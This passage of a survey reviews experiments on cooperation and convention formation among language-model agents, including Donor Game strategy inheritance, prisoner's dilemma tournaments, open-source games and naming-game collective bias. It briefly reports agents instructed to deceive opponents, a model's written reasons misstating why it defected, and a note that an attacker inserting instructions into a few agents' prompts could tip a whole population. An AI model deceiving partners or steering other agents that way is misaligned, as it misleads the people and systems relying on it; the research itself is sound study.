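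In a second experiment, agents could not tell their opponents apart, and cooperation was more common when most of their connections were to agents with the same genes. But the genes never changed, and no agent reproduced or died. Rosseau and colleagues built Hamilton's rule into the reward, so the experiments show that Q-learners can find the behaviour that such a reward favours, but not that selection would produce the reward. Experiments with evolving populations and deep reinforcement learning were still only planned.

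Designers have also combined concern for the total with concern for equality, as FMTL does. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, gave neural-network agents an objective with two settings. For two agents with returns r and s, it is

(αr^ρ + (1 − α)s^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where α is the weight on the agent's own return and a lower ρ means a stronger dislike of inequality. Suppose α is one half. If ρ is 1, the objective is the plain average, and returns of 4 and 1 are better than 2 each. If ρ is −1, the unequal pair is worth only 1.6 and the equal pair still 2, so the order reverses. In Cleanup and Harvest, these agents earned more in total than ordinary learners or learners with only an aversion to inequality, and shared it more equally. Altruism mainly encouraged agents to contribute, and fairness led them to do so mutually.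 The researchers set the form of the objective, and selection played no part.

Like FMTL and the evolved reward networks, this objective requires each agent to know what the others earn. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes that requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then uses the same predictor on what it observes another agent seeing and doing, to estimate what it would have earned in that agent's place. These estimates replace the true rewards in a social objective, such as benevolence or an aversion to inequality.

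In the game Escape Room, three of five agents must each give up 1 unit of reward to pull a lever before the others can leave and earn 10 each. Ordinary learners never pull it, because doing so only helps others. Two versions of the new method reached the best possible total of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards. In Cleanup, inequality-averse agents that used estimated rewards produced more apples than those that saw the true rewards, and the poorest agent received more than twice as much. However, the agents that used estimates also took expected future rewards into account, which may explain the difference. If only past rewards count, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even though it is about to collect apples.

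Mohamed and colleagues also chose the form of each objective rather than letting the objectives evolve. They tuned the settings in trial runs, selecting once for the group's total return and once for Nash welfare, a measure that falls sharply if any agent has very little. They then trained new agents with the chosen settings.

In Cleanup, the two criteria favoured different objectives. Selecting for the total favoured agents that saw the true rewards, and the most productive of these collected 1,530 apples. But the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Selecting for Nash welfare favoured agents that relied on estimates. The best of these produced about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. If a developer instead copied whichever individuals earned most, the unequal group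 would lose its cleaners first, and would then have no apples to collect.

Estimates worked less well in a version of Harvest, where agents that saw the true rewards collected more apples, although one agent got almost all the extra. Inequality-averse agents also stopped cooperating when each could see only part of the map, because they misjudged the prospects of agents elsewhere. During training, the method still gives every agent information about what the others see and do, and its estimates match the true rewards only if all the agents value the same things. When two of five agents valued apples twice as highly as the other three did, the method still helped the poorest agent, but the agents divided the apples without regard to who valued them more.

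## Experiments on which language-model strategies spread

The neural networks in the previous section changed their weights as they played. A language model usually plays with fixed weights, but it can adapt in context, changing its behaviour in response to text such as a record of earlier rounds or a strategy that another agent wrote. This adaptation lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt. Experimenters can also use selection, letting a prompt, a strategy or a whole model become more common when it earns more. Selection works even if no agent learns anything. Training changes the weights, so its effects can carry over to new conversations and unrelated tasks.

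The replicator equation describes selection among models well, as long as each model's average payoff against every other model stays the same. It describes adaptation in context less well, because its derivations from learning rules assume many small steps, while a model that rereads the game's history may reverse its strategy in a single round.

### Strategies passed between generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let agents hand down written strategies in the Donor Game. Twelve agents running on the same model start with 10 units each. They form pairs every round, and the donor in each pair decides how much to give the recipient, who gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles for 12 rounds and never meet the same partner twice, so giving can benefit the donor only through reputation. Donors see how the recipient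 has recently behaved.

Each agent writes its strategy before play begins. After play, the six richest agents survive, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and write their own. This continues for ten generations.

Cooperation in such a game is fragile even in theory. If donors help only recipients with a good record, free riders lose out as long as donors know the record often enough. Here that means more than half the time, because the recipient gains twice what the donor gives up. But a donor who helps everyone does just as well as these selective donors, and if such donors become common, free riders can invade. A stable rule has to treat refusing a free rider as justified, so donors need to know whom a recipient refused as well as how often.

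In Vallinder and Hughes's experiments, societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended with much higher average resources than societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those of GPT-4o. Over the generations, Claude's strategies added more elaborate ways to punish free riders, including checks on how an agent's past recipients had treated others. GPT-4o's strategies became less trusting, and Gemini's changed little. Letting agents spend resources to punish others raised average resources only in the Claude societies. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending on the strategies its first generation happened to write.

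In most evolutionary models, newcomers copy a successful strategy with random errors. In this experiment, they read several strategies and write a new one, and their instructions state both the goal and the rule that the best half survives. An increase in giving can therefore come from selection, from the newcomers' revisions, or from both. Selection by itself works against giving in the short run, because a donor who gives 5 units becomes 5 poorer and makes a rival 10 richer, and survival depends on rank within the same group of twelve. Generous agents survive only if other donors reward them enough to offset this disadvantage.

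### Tournaments against classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran selection on whole models. Their main tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and of two language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI. Everyone played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against everyone else, with the same payoffs as in earlier sections. The number of copies of each player was then multiplied by

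(its average score per move ÷ the mean score of all strategies)²

and rounded to a whole number. There were five such phases in each tournament.

A match ended after any given round with a probability of 10, 25 or 75 per cent, depending on the tournament, and never lasted more than 30 rounds. This probability determines whether cooperation is worthwhile. Against an opponent that cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, a player facing a 10 per cent probability earns about 29 points on average by always cooperating and 14 by always defecting. At 75 per cent, the averages are 4 for cooperating and 5.3 for defecting.

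Across seven tournaments, the language models made almost 32,000 decisions, and selection rarely eliminated them. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did badly among hostile opponents as a result. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated OpenAI's model and all but one of its other rivals. Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the last tournament, was even more cooperative than OpenAI's model and the quickest to forgive, yet it scored higher than OpenAI's model.

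The models could have learned about this game from the large literature on it. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that a model could not have found the winning strategy in any text, because matches ended at random, one opponent moved at random and some of the other opponents were language models. They conclude that the reasons the models wrote before each move guided their choices. That does not quite follow, because the literature also contains general advice to cooperate when many rounds are likely to remain, which would help in all these tournaments.

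The written reasons can also be wrong. In one example, Gemini played against a version of tit-for-tat that forgives a defection one time in ten. Gemini defected after three rounds, and its written reasons were that the opponent had defected twice and that the match might end soon. But this opponent defects only in response to a defection, so Gemini's own earlier defections had caused both. The match had a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round. If Gemini had just defected, cooperating from then on would have earned 9.3 points on average, compared with 5.6 for defecting. If it had just cooperated, the averages would have been 12 and 9.2.

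The small population makes the survival results less certain. A strategy with two copies gains another if its score is 12 per cent above the mean and loses one if its score is 14 per cent below, before the total is adjusted back to 24. Random variation in match length could push a strategy past such a threshold, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each combination of models and ending probability only once.

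### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because earlier work had found them unreliable at choosing single moves. The models wrote strategies with an aggressive, a cooperative or a neutral attitude. Selection then acted on these attitudes, and the aggressive one usually lost. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and again in *Not a Monolith* (2026) with four models from Chinese laboratories.

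Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude, and a language model turned them into computer programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. In some conditions, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed by noise. The simulated population had 12 agents, each with a fixed attitude, who drew a strategy written for that attitude for every match. Selection followed a Moran process. At each step, one agent reproduced, with a probability that rose with its payoff, and its copy replaced a randomly chosen agent. This continued until all 12 agents had the same attitude.

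The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents when the prompt described the game directly. The first two rows are Willis and colleagues' results, and the others are from 500 runs per condition.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-4o** | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
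| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 9 | 42 | 37 | 75 |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 1 | 44 | 19 | 77 |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 2 | 28 | 17 | 59 |
| **GLM-5.1** | 8 | 35 | 45 | 72 |
| *Expected by chance* | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Aggression never did better than chance without noise, but with noise it did for DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM from both starting points. Mistakes hurt strategies that rely on retaliation, such as tit-for-tat.

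These figures measure how well a model's aggressive strategies do against its cooperative ones. They do not show which attitude the model would choose, because the experimenter chose it. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive programs defected almost all the time, its cooperative programs retaliated, and the aggressive programs averaged 1.06 points a round, compared with 2.3 for the cooperative ones. A model that wrote cleverer aggressive strategies would look less cooperative on this test, even if it were just as inclined to cooperate.

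The results also provide little evidence about whether cooperative or neutral strategies are better. Programs of these two kinds nearly always cooperate with each other, so once the aggressive agents are gone, the winner depends largely on drift. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cooperative and neutral attitudes each took over in 49 per cent of runs from an equal start. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that cooperation was the most common ending for ten of twelve combinations of Western model and prompt. For the Chinese models it was the most common in six of twelve, but this rose to nine when a different model turned a tenth of the strategies into code. That change moved the share of aggressive endings by at most 4 percentage points, so this share is the more reliable measure.

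The wording of the prompt affected the results considerably. One version disguised the game as a practical problem, such as a trade negotiation, and then translated the resulting strategy into moves. Without noise, this made aggressive strategies win more often from both starting points for nine of the ten models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, their win rate rose from 2 to 24 per cent from an equal start, and from 24 to 65 per cent from an aggressive majority. Part of cooperation's advantage may therefore come from models recognising a famous game and recalling strategies that do well in it, although the new story and the added translation step could also explain some of the difference.

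With another prompt, models criticised and rewrote their first strategy, which helped aggressive strategies in all eight newer models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average payoff of aggressive strategies rose from 61 to 91 per cent of the average for cooperative ones, and the share of runs they won from an equal start rose from 2 to 23 per cent. A general instruction to improve a strategy can therefore remove much of the disadvantage that kept aggression rare.

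In the first column, the Chinese models range from 1 to 9 per cent and the four newer Western models from 2 to 14, but both groups average 5. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that laboratories differ more than regions do. But Google's two models, at 2 and 14 per cent, differ more than any two Chinese models. Most laboratories have only one model in the comparison, so it is hard to separate the laboratory's influence from the model's. All 500 runs in a condition also use the same 25 strategies per attitude, so more runs cannot show how much the results would change with a new set of strategies.

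Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that in a later experiment by Willis and others, with hundreds of agents under cultural evolution, newer models made outcomes worse for the group. The contrast could come from the larger population or the different form of selection.

### Programs that read each other

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the opponent's program before choosing a move. A program can therefore commit to cooperating only if the other program would too, which players who simply pick actions cannot do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave agents running on the model Kimi K2 one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the other player, or maximise it using deception where that helps.

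Two agents met for ten "meta-rounds". In each, both agents wrote programs, the programs played ten rounds of a game, and the agents saw the results and each other's code before writing again. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, where players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point when it collects a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player collects a coin of that colour.

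The agents adapted in context. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified only 9.9 per cent of later changes as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The programs became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, but more complicated in the Coin Game. Programs also read the opponent's code less after the first meta-round, since agents could respond to it when they wrote their next program.

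Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then averaged the payoffs for every pairing of the three types and used them in the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable, so the starting shares determined which type took over. All types tended to earn most against cooperative agents, but the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

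The payoff table stayed fixed while the shares of each type changed. In a real population, an agent that began to meet mostly deceptive opponents could write different programs, which would change the payoffs. The length of each encounter may also matter, as it did in McAvoy and colleagues' simulations, so the type favoured over ten meta-rounds might differ from the type favoured over a hundred.

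Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models understand strategic programs or only recognise their names. They showed the models 239 published programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. Reasoning step by step, Kimi K2 was right 86.7 per cent of the time, and 83.0 per cent after every name in the code had been scrambled. The model can evidently follow unfamiliar-looking code, but this does not show that it could devise tit-for-tat without having read about it. Cooperation did not survive in the Coin Game, which has no equally famous solution, though the reason may instead be that the game is harder to program.

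### Responses to larger payoffs

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves its equilibria unchanged. Under the replicator equation, it changes how fast a population evolves but not the path it follows. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such scaling changes how language models play. Five models each played the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with payoffs multiplied by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They played 10,000 ten-round games in total, spread over five languages.

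Every model's cooperation rate varied with the size of the payoffs. Grok 4.20 cooperated between 27 and 91 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 Nano between 44 and 68, and Claude Haiku 4.5 between 37 and 45. In six of the ten pairs of models, the two models' cooperation rates were negatively correlated across payoff sizes.

Evolutionary models of finite populations do predict that payoff size has an effect. If individuals imitate those who earn more, larger payoffs make imitation less random, as a larger α does in α-Rank. In Han and colleagues' simulated population of four simple strategies, unconditional defection approached complete dominance as payoffs grew. The Q-learners discussed earlier also cooperate less when payoffs are larger, at a fixed temperature. The pooled language models did the opposite. With factors of 0.25 or more, 26 to 31 per cent of their play most resembled unconditional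 defection, compared with 45 to 100 per cent in the simulated population.

Han and colleagues present this gap as a descriptive finding, not a test of evolutionary theory. The experiment did not select models by their payoffs, so the theory makes no prediction about them. GPT and Grok account for most of the reversal, so the pooled trend poorly describes the other three models. However, the result does count against using a model's behaviour in one such game as evidence of what selection would produce.

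At the two smallest payoff sizes, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative", and Qwen and Grok did so at every payoff size. For Qwen, the difference was 91 percentage points with the smallest payoffs. The prompt describes the players as suspects under interrogation, so "cooperative" might mean helping the police. But that ambiguity alone would not explain why the instruction's effect also changed with payoff size.

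Calling a model's play "tit-for-tat" can also mislead. About 95 per cent of the games that the researchers' classifier labelled that way did not exactly match any of the four simple strategies. For all five models, choices depended more on the model's own previous move than on its partner's.

### Cooperation that ignores the risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool holds less than 120 units at the end, then with probability p everyone loses whatever they have kept. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and is certain to keep the other 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) units on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only when p is above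 one half.

When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models contributed close to 20 units at every positive risk. In the original experiment with people, by contrast, half the groups reached the target at a risk of 90 per cent and none did at 10 per cent. Four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero, where a contribution helps nobody. Huynh and colleagues then told the models that only their own final payoff mattered:

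| Average contribution per player | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
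| *Best for the group* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why Claude and Gemini contributed at 10 per cent risk, but not why Grok contributed at zero risk.

Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly when asked separately whether contributing or keeping the money would earn more. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did. When five scripted partners contributed so much that the target was safe, Grok contributed another 16 units on average after the outcome was settled. All of these were inexpensive models that a company might deploy in large numbers, and the Qwen and Grok versions did not use extended reasoning. More reasoning might not increase cooperation, since Huynh and colleagues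 cite work in which reasoning models contributed less to a public good.

Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from games between different models to simulate a population in which agents copy the models that earn more. Which model won depended on the population's size. With only six agents, all in the same game, everyone has the same risk of loss, so whoever contributes least earns most. Selection favoured Qwen, which typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. All-Gemini groups reached the target in every game, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30. When the risk of loss was 90 per cent, the models that selection favoured reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for models picked at random.

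With 30 agents that formed new groups at random, selection favoured Gemini when the risk was 50 or 90 per cent. An agent could now earn less than others in its group but more than agents in groups that had failed. McAvoy and colleagues' fairness-minded learners spread in a similar way. Selection switched from favouring Qwen to favouring Gemini at a population of seven or eight. But at a risk of 10 per cent, selection favoured Qwen at both population sizes, and the other results changed when selection was weak or when one of the competing models was missing.

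Selection can also act on whole groups. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and others, in which prompts evolved while the models stayed the same. Selection on individual payoffs led to defection, but selection between groups kept the prompts prosocial. Wang and Hughes's team found a similar difference when they evolved reward networks for the orchard games.

### Training through play

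All these experiments left the models' weights unchanged. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner propose training the models on the payoffs from open-source games, using a method called policy-space response oracles. The method trains a new strategy against the current mixture of strategies, adds it to the list and measures the payoffs again, so the payoff table would change along with the players. This training might not produce cooperation. In an earlier experiment they cite, reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies did not reach cooperative equilibria.

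Researchers could distinguish the effect of training from adaptation in context by giving the trained model a new game with no record of earlier play. If it still behaves differently from the original model, the difference must be in its weights. They would also need to vary the payoffs, wording and partners, because a model may have learned to cooperate only in the version of the game it trained on.

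## Experiments on how language-model biases and conventions shift

In the cooperation experiments, some strategies earned more than others, so selection could favour them. In a naming game, two agents each pick a word, and both gain if the words match and lose if they differ. Matching on any word brings the same reward, so if a population of language models favours one word, the cause must be chance, the models' own biases or the way they respond to each other.

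### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran this game in populations whose agents all used the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt described its last five interactions, including what its partners had chosen. The prompt did not mention a population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group.

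The main experiments used 24 agents, ten letters and four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama). With every model, the agents settled on a single letter. All but the Llama 2 populations agreed by round 15, with each agent getting a turn or two per round on average. Populations of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

The models' weights never changed. Since an agent remembers only five interactions, a convention lasts because the agents keep confirming it to one another.

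### Bias that appears only in groups

Over many runs, some letters won much more often than others, whereas chance alone would have made them win about equally often. The favourites differed between models. Individual agents' preferences explained some of this bias. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A in their first interaction, and populations settled on A. But when agents chose from ten letters that didn't include A, Claude and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference in their first choices, and their populations still favoured some letters. This is collective bias, a population's tendency to settle on one option more often than its members' individual preferences would suggest.

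To trace its source, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, not significantly different from half. In its second interaction, it nearly always repeated its first letter if that had succeeded and switched if it had failed, so neither letter had a clear advantage yet.

The bias appeared in the third interaction. Agents that had failed twice, using a different letter each time, copied their latest partner's choice 84.8 per cent of the time if it was M, but only 45.1 per cent of the time if it was Q. Across the eight most likely histories, agents chose M 56.3 per cent of the time on average. They then met M more often, succeeded with it more often and so repeated it more often.

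This asymmetry was already in the model's weights, and interaction exposed it. A test with an empty memory misses it because it measures only how the model responds before any interaction.

### Committed minorities

Once a population had settled on one of the two letters, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always named the other. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to overturn a convention. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3, or about one agent in 48, to 67 per cent for Llama 2. The letter that usually won was harder to displace. Llama 3.1 populations that started with the other letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

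The thresholds are not strictly comparable. The Llama 3 populations had 48 agents with a memory of three interactions, while the others had 24 agents with a memory of five. For the other models, the threshold was the smallest share that succeeded within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time. The low thresholds still matter for security because an attacker who can insert instructions into a few agents' prompts may be able to change what the rest do.

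### Do the models already know the game?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may be reproducing results from their training data. When they showed a model the prompt, it identified the task as a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted rapid agreement. They also argued that agreement is trivial if agents keep whichever word last matched.

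Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models misunderstood the situation. When asked whether they faced one player or a whole population, all the tested models said one player every time. If each pair kept its first successful letter, different pairs would keep different letters, and the population would not agree. Knowing the game also does not tell an agent which letter will become the convention. And if the models were following a memorised script, they should have kept an established convention instead of switching to a minority's.

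A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose agents always repeat a word after a success and copy their partner's word after a failure. When an agent that says Q meets one that says M, they swap words, so the number of agents using each word never changes and the population never agrees. Agreement must therefore depend on how the agents respond to longer histories.

The reply is most convincing about collective bias and tipping points, because these vary between models in ways that no published experiment specifies. It is less convincing about where the agents' habits come from, because a model could learn how people settle on conventions from ordinary text, without recalling any experiment. Flint Ashery and colleagues themselves say that it is hard to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides what a model already knows.

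### The effect of group size

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the number of agents, using four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, such as "straight" and "gay". For every possible memory of up to five interactions (1,365 in total), they recorded in a table the probability that a model would choose each word. The simulated agents looked up their probabilities in this table, because calling a language model for every move would have been too expensive in large populations.

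The table describes the model's disposition in this game and stays fixed throughout. As agents interact, they only move from one row to another.

To measure individual bias, Flint and colleagues used the row for an empty memory. They called a model neutral if its probabilities were within about 0.7 percentage points of an even split. To measure collective bias, they ran 1,000 simulations with 24 agents and counted how often each word won. Interaction had three kinds of effect, all of which occurred with both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1:

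- It amplified a bias. Agents that initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on it more often than that leaning would suggest.
- It created a bias. Agents that were neutral between "White" and "African" usually settled on "African".
- It reversed a bias. Agents that initially leaned towards "straight" usually settled on "gay".

Collective bias differed considerably between models. Llama populations almost always settled on the same word of a pair, while GPT-4o populations showed only mild bias. Individual agents running Qwen's QwQ-32B were close to neutral, but their populations' bias ranged from weak to strong depending on the words. Populations of Microsoft's Phi-4 behaved most like a standard naming-game model in which each agent has a fixed bias, but departed strongly from it for five of the eleven pairs. Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" over "his", while Llama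 and GPT-4o populations settled on "his", although the four models had nearly identical individual tendencies for this pair.

These words are only labels to match in the game, so a population's convergence on "gay" does not reflect a view about anyone. But the result shows that testing one copy of a model may not predict even the direction of a group's bias.

The favoured word won more often as populations grew, until it won whenever a population agreed. Two agents were enough for this when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", but when Qwen chose between "Black" and "White", chance still affected the outcome in populations of around 10,000. Population size could also change the direction of the bias, since Llama's reversal towards "gay" appeared only with six or more agents.

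For very large populations, Flint and colleagues derived an equation without any randomness. Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The first term removes agents whose memories change, and the sum adds those whose memories become k. The population is at rest when every agent remembers only one word. For most word pairs, either only the favoured word is stable, or both words are stable but the population starts in the region that leads to the favoured one. When Llama chooses between "less" and "more", neither word is stable, and large populations keep using both.

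### Chance against bias

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains with a simple model why chance decides in small populations and bias in large ones. There are N agents and K labels, and each agent has a probability of using each label. At every step, the following happens:

1. Two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as listener.
2. The speaker draws m labels from its own probabilities and sends them. The number m is the bandwidth.
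3. The listener moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards the proportions in the message. The number α is the adaptation rate.

The update has the same form as Cross learning, except that the listener moves towards the word it heard instead of an action that earned it a reward. If an agent is equally likely to say "cat" or "dog" and α is 0.5, hearing "cat" once raises its probability of saying "cat" to 75 per cent, so it is then likely to pass the word on. The speaker may also have been equally likely to say either word, but the listener hears only the one it said. A word chosen by chance can therefore spread through the population. If speakers could send their exact probabilities, a population in which every agent started at 50 per cent would stay there.

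This is drift, which Tanaka calls "memetic drift". To measure agreement, he averages the agents' probabilities for each label, squares the averages and adds them up. The total U is 1/K when all labels are equally common and 1 when everyone agrees. The approximate number of interactions t until U reaches a chosen level U* is

t ≈ (mN²/α²) log[(1 − 1/K)/(1 − U*)]

With 24 agents, three labels, m = 1 and α = 0.5, U reaches 0.9 after about 4,400 interactions. With ten times as many agents, it takes a hundred times as many interactions in total, or ten times as many per agent.

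Now suppose that there are two labels and speakers have a slight bias towards the first. The bias h multiplies the odds of saying that label by eʰ. If a population starts evenly divided, the probability that the first label wins is about

1/(1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α

If Γ is close to zero, the outcome is almost a coin toss. If Γ is large, the favoured label almost always wins. Take h = 0.02, which makes an undecided speaker choose the first label 50.5 per cent of the time:

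| Agents (N) | Bandwidth (m) | Adaptation rate (α) | Γ | Chance that the favoured label wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 98% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 88% |

In a larger population, each chance event affects a smaller share of the agents, so the bias has more influence. A longer message also reduces the effect of chance because it represents the speaker's probabilities more accurately. Agents that adapt faster reach agreement sooner, but the label they agree on depends more on chance because each listener reacts strongly to a small sample. With m = 1 and α = 0.5, bias starts to outweigh chance at about α/(mh), or 25 agents.

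A bias can therefore be too small to detect in one agent and still determine what a hundred agents do. In 10,000 choices by a single agent, the standard error is half a percentage point, as large as the bias in the example. This qualifies the finding that Llama 3.1 was individually unbiased between Q and M. If its true probability of choosing M was the measured 50.8 per cent, Tanaka's formula would give M an 82 per cent chance of winning among 24 agents, with m = 1 and α = 0.5. The much larger asymmetry in the third interaction shows that memory matters too, but the effects of memory and individual bias are hard to distinguish using only the final outcome.

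Tanaka tested the predictions on populations of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that named an object with made-up labels and received no reward. In both models, early drift scaled roughly as 1/N² and the time to agreement roughly as N². In GPT-4o, early drift also scaled as 1/m. When GPT-4o agents instead chose between "dog" and "cat", the winner varied from run to run with eight agents but was consistently "cat" with 800. Tanaka estimated α by fitting the model to the results, so the tests are better evidence for how drift changes with N and m than for any particular value of α.

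The formula does not explain every result from the other naming games. In the formula, a group can amplify a constant bias h but never reverse it, whereas Flint and colleagues found reversals because their agents' biases depended on memory. Under drift alone, 200 agents should need about eight times as many rounds to reach agreement as 24 agents, but Flint Ashery and colleagues found that they needed about the same number. Those agents earned points for matching, and both partners remembered each meeting, so they may have moved towards the more common word faster than they would have by copying at random.

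In Tanaka's experiments, too, the agents adapted only in context, so a new population of the same model could agree on a different label.

### Predicting changes of opinion

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied about 10,000 communities in which agents discussed a question and explained their views. In a naming game, by contrast, no answer is correct and agents have no reasons to give each other for their choices. Most communities had 32 agents and ran for eight rounds. The questions were either mathematics problems with two possible answers or political statements to accept or reject. For the political statements, each agent received a profile based on a real person. For the mathematics problems, each agent received the solution to a different problem, which served as its expertise.

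Some pairs of agents had friendly ties, some had unfriendly ties and others did not communicate. In every round, each agent read its neighbours' latest messages, sorted by type of tie, and answered again. It did not see messages from earlier rounds.

To predict the answers, El and colleagues adapted the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how atoms in a magnet align with their neighbours. Let F be the number of friendly neighbours who currently say yes minus the number who say no, and let E be the same difference for unfriendly neighbours. The probability that an agent says yes in the next round is

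1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h = g + aF + cE

Here h is the total pressure towards yes, not Tanaka's bias. The agent's own leaning, g, is estimated from its profile and the question, while a and c measure the influence of friendly and unfriendly neighbours. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, a was 3.00 and c was −0.47. An agent with no leaning and a single neighbour who says yes would say yes 95 per cent of the time if the neighbour is friendly and 38 per cent if the neighbour is unfriendly. For Google's small Gemma model, the figures are 73 and 55 per cent, so even an unfriendly neighbour makes agreement slightly more likely.

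In all four main models, friendly ties pulled agents' opinions together much more strongly than unfriendly ties pushed them apart. Agents usually began with weak opinions and became more certain as they talked, and more and more communities reached consensus.

Agents seldom switch sides, so a method that always predicts no change would score well on plain accuracy. El and colleagues therefore gave equal weight to cases where the agent switched and cases where it did not, and to yes and no answers. By this measure, the fitted model predicted the next round with 75 to 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for assuming no change. Predictions of all eight rounds from the initial opinions were 61 to 77 per cent accurate. These longer predictions were sometimes barely more accurate than those of a method that ignored who was connected to whom. For Gemma on mathematics problems in new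 random networks, the scores were 68.4 and 68.3 per cent.

The approach also worked for a mixed community of 64 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, predicting the next round with about 80 per cent accuracy. But repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently, so chance limits what any such model can predict about a single community.

Discussion helped on mathematics problems. Communities switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse, and neighbours with the right answer had more influence. The fitted model includes only which answer each neighbour gave, so it cannot show whether better arguments caused this.

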